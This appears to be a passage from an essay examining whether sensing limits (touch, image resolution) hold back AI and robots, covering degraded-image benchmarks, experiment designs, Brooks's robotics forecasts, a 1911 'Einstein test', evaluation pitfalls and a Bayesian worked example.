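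The results for blur, the distortion most like a poor sensor, are less favourable to machines. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data after ranking the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. This let them compare the severity of different distortions, such as blur and loss of contrast, on a common scale. When blur was strong but people could still recognise some of the objects, they often outperformed the models. Similarly, *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that people could easily read broken-up Chinese characters and overlapping English words that defeated vision-language models. In both cases the information was in the picture, so a better model could in principle use it.

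Recent general models give mixed results on degraded images. In *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which uses problems from primary schools, average accuracy was 38 percent on clean pictures and about 30 percent on pictures with faults such as faded photocopied lines. The best models showed the largest drops. But the clean and faulty pictures came from different problems, which may have differed in difficulty. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) avoids this by comparing clean and degraded versions of the same 170 diagrams. Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of them perfectly at full resolution and 165 at half resolution, a difference that could easily be chance.

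The people in all these studies had learned to see with sharp vision and saw degraded pictures only when they were tested. Someone who had only ever seen blurred pictures might do much worse. Testing how much detail matters for learning takes a different kind of study.

### Matched learners with and without a sense

One test is to train two copies of a model on the same examples, but remove a sense or reduce the resolution for one of them, then repeat the comparison with far more examples. Orhan's resolution experiment and the robot touch comparisons in earlier sections covered parts of this test, but mostly with small amounts of data. A gap at one training set size doesn't show whether more data would close it.

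The table gives invented failure rates for a robot in two cases. In the first, cameras provide the same useful information as touch, but the robot learns from them more slowly. In the second, touch provides information that the cameras never pick up.

| Hours of practice | With touch | Cameras only, slower learning | Cameras only, missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 61% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 7% | 13% |
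| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 10.3% |

After 100 hours, the slow learner fails twice as often as the robot with touch. After a million hours it has almost caught up, while the other camera-only robot is stuck at a failure rate of about 10 percent. If a skilled worker fails 2 percent of the time, only the last column supports premise 3. A serious test would therefore need to measure failure rates after at least three widely spaced amounts of practice, and continue until one version was as reliable as a buyer would expect.

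The same study can vary resolution instead of removing a sense. If a machine with coarse touch sensors levels off at a 5 percent failure rate and one with sensors ten times finer levels off at 1 percent, sensing resolution limits performance on that task. If both level off at 5 percent, the limit is something other than resolution.

### The same input with more compute

Researchers can separate the compute limit from the sensing limit by keeping the input fixed and letting the machine do more calculation. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 85 picture puzzles that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent, and letting models reason for longer barely helped.

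People solved the puzzles from the same pictures, so the pictures were detailed enough. Models given more inference compute still did not find the answers. The most likely explanation is the way the models process pictures. Most of them convert a picture into a fixed sequence of tokens once, whereas a person keeps looking back at it with new guesses in mind. When Zhang and colleagues let AI agents write and run their own image-analysis programs, scores rose to between 24.7 and 50.6 percent. This suggests that different methods can extract much more from the same pictures.

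The experiment has two gaps. It did not vary training compute, which might matter more than time spent reasoning. The models may also lose detail when they convert the picture into tokens, which would be a resolution limit in the software that a better camera would not fix. The study dates from July 2026, and newer models may already score higher.

A complete test would vary both resolution and training compute, but finer images also take more compute to process. Doubling the resolution in each direction roughly quadruples the compute, so any improvement could come from either the added detail or the extra compute. A fair comparison is a model with four times as many parameters trained on the coarse images, since it uses about the same compute. If the model trained on fine images performs better, detail matters. If the larger model does as well or better, extra compute alone can provide whatever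 benefit the detail gave. If neither improves on the original model, the cause is probably the training data or the method.

### Forecasts with dates

Experiments can't show what will arrive soon. Testing that requires dated predictions, like the one Dettmers made for the end of scaling. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He labelled each one "NET" (no earlier than) or "BY" with a year, or "NIML" (not in my lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050).

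Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions held up well but were overall "a little too optimistic", although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. In mid-2026, he settled seven more ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In two of these, he had predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing, and none would be in service carrying parcels from a van to inside the front door. He scored both as correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. Nineteen predictions remain open, all with dates of 2030 or later.

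His clearest recent miss was expecting tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business was instead building new vehicles, and the other had paused its flights to work on a Moon lander.

This record is good evidence that Brooks judges the pace of new technology well, but much weaker evidence that touch is what holds robots back. Many of his predictions give only a "no earlier than" date, so they can fail only if something happens early. Someone who had written "not before 2050" next to every item would also have scored well. His prediction about dexterous robot hands is riskier because it gives a range, with general availability no earlier than 2030 and by 2040. But even that prediction doesn't specify a cause for the delay. Parcel robots, for example, could be late because of stairs, cost or liability.

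Scoring also gets harder when the meaning of a prediction changes. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he meant cars that needed no remote help. He now counts Waymo's cars, even though staff can advise them remotely, which makes his prediction easier to disprove. But he also claims as accurate the predictions he files under "hemming and hawing", where a product looks like what he said would take longer but differs from what companies promised. That distinction is reasonable for taxis with remote helpers, but a less careful forecaster could use it to excuse almost any failed prediction.

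His newest forecast about robots is that usable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He and a robot company could easily disagree about whether it has come true. A better forecast would be that no robot on sale by a given date will do a fixed list of ten chores in unfamiliar homes with 99 percent success and in no more than twice the time a person takes. A second forecast, about robots without touch sensors, would test whether touch made the difference.

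### Could a model that knows only 1911 discover general relativity?

According to the news report *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911, then testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as proof of AGI. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of test for other known scientific breakthroughs.

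The test bears on the sensing argument because Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could not invent Einstein's assumptions without some simulated sensory experience of the physical world. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do the mathematics if someone gave it those assumptions. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy points out that Newton's theory fitted almost every observation in 1911. The one known exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet. A program that looks for patterns in data would therefore have had almost no reason to replace the theory. Einstein began by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity.

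Even if he is right, the missing ingredient is not fine sensory detail. The feeling of weightlessness in a fall is a very simple signal that a phone's motion sensor can register, and people have described the feeling in writing.

A bigger problem with the cutoff date is that Einstein had already published in 1907 the idea that acceleration and gravity have the same effects, so it would be in the training data. A model that succeeded would have worked from Einstein's starting point to his equations, which Zahavy already considers plausible. Testing whether a model could reach that starting point itself would require data that stops before 1907.

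Even so, success would be strong evidence that a system can make major theoretical discoveries from text alone. It would not show that science in general can do without senses, because the old books and journals contain centuries of other people's observations. It would also be very little evidence about whether a robot can do physical tasks such as peeling an orange.

Failure would be much weaker evidence than success, because the cause could be too little text, too little compute or a poor training method. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest models trained on old text, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens published before 1930. That is less than a hundredth of the text used for Qwen3. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A model limited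 to still older text would have even less to learn from. Failure also would not show that the model was worse than a human expert, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity.

A hobbyist has already tried an easier version, in which a model is given physics from before 1905 and has to derive special relativity. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reports that the model showed occasional physical insight but did not derive the theory.

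Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 does not work reliably, according to *Time Machine Experiments*, and modern text-recognition software can introduce present-day facts into scans of old books. Hiding names isn't enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a language model to pick out which of two theories reinterpreted the existing physics. Across five episodes, accuracy fell from 87 percent to 48 percent, about chance, after the researchers removed all the names. For relativity it stayed at 100 percent, because the model recognised the algebra. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes the safer approach of training a model from scratch on old text. It then asks the model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, because knowledge of events after the cut-off would show that later information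 had leaked in.

The test would be far more informative about sensing if developers also trained a second model on the same old text plus thousands of hours of video of objects falling, rolling and colliding, with no speech or writing. Zahavy's view would gain a lot of support if only the second model found the theory, but the sensing argument would gain almost nothing if both models failed.

### What can spoil a test

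Whether a machine counts as superhuman depends on how researchers tested the humans. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people 960 questions about pictures under four conditions. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before they knew the question scored 66.9 percent, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 81.0 percent. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score but only 6 beat the second. The researchers also checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind, and 52 of them gave no human score. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, the best models beat people who had only a fifth of a second to look, which is less impressive than beating people who could look carefully.

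Leaks can also make coarse input seem good enough when the model isn't using it. If a question asks what colour the banana is, a model can answer "yellow" without using the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checks for this by blurring the picture step by step and recording whether the answer changes. If a model still gives the same correct answer when the picture is too blurred for anyone to recognise, the answer probably didn't come from the picture. Researchers should remove such questions before drawing conclusions about resolution.

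Differences in practice can favour either the machine or the person. The networks that beat people at recognising noisy pictures in 2018 had trained on that exact kind of noise, while the people had not. A household robot may have only a few hours of practice at a chore, while the person it is compared with has handled objects for decades. Researchers could test both on a task that is new to them, such as sorting unfamiliar objects by feel, and compare scores after equal practice and again after both have stopped improving. Earlier experience would still help the person, so researchers should also report how much data the machine learned from before the test.

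Failures are the hardest results to interpret because they can have so many causes. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that AI may struggle with legal reasoning because nobody can mark millions of arguments quickly and accurately, and with medical reasoning because medical knowledge is too limited. A better sensor would not speed up feedback on legal arguments. A failure therefore supports the sensing argument only if the machine improves when researchers change the sensor and nothing else.

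### Updating on one robot result

Bayes' rule can be used to decide how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person is 60 percent confident that robots cannot do household work reliably without much better touch sensors (the sensing limit). A company then announces a trial of a robot with cameras but no touch sensors. To pass, the robot must do ten new chores in unfamiliar homes with 99 percent success.

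If the sensing limit is real, a pass is unlikely but possible, since the ten chores might happen to need little touch. Say the chance is 10 percent. If there is no such limit, the robot could still fail because of weak fingers or poor planning, so say the chance of a pass is 40 percent. After a pass, the person's confidence in the sensing limit should be:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.06 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 27 percent

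After a failure, it should be:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 69 percent

A pass lowers confidence by 33 points and a failure raises it by only 9, because the robot was likely to fail under either view. Brooks would probably start higher than 60 percent and the robot companies much lower. But if they agreed on how likely a pass is under each view, the same result would shift their confidence in the same direction.

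Those chances depend on the quality of the test. Suppose the company publishes only a video of its best attempts. It could probably produce one even if the sensing limit is real, so the chances might be 70 percent with the limit and 90 percent without it. Confidence in the limit then falls only from 60 to 54 percent. If the company instead passed the full trial, and a second company then passed it with a different robot in other homes, the second pass would lower confidence from 27 to about 9 percent. A repeat by the first robot in the same homes should count for much less, because whatever made those chores easy the first time would still be present.
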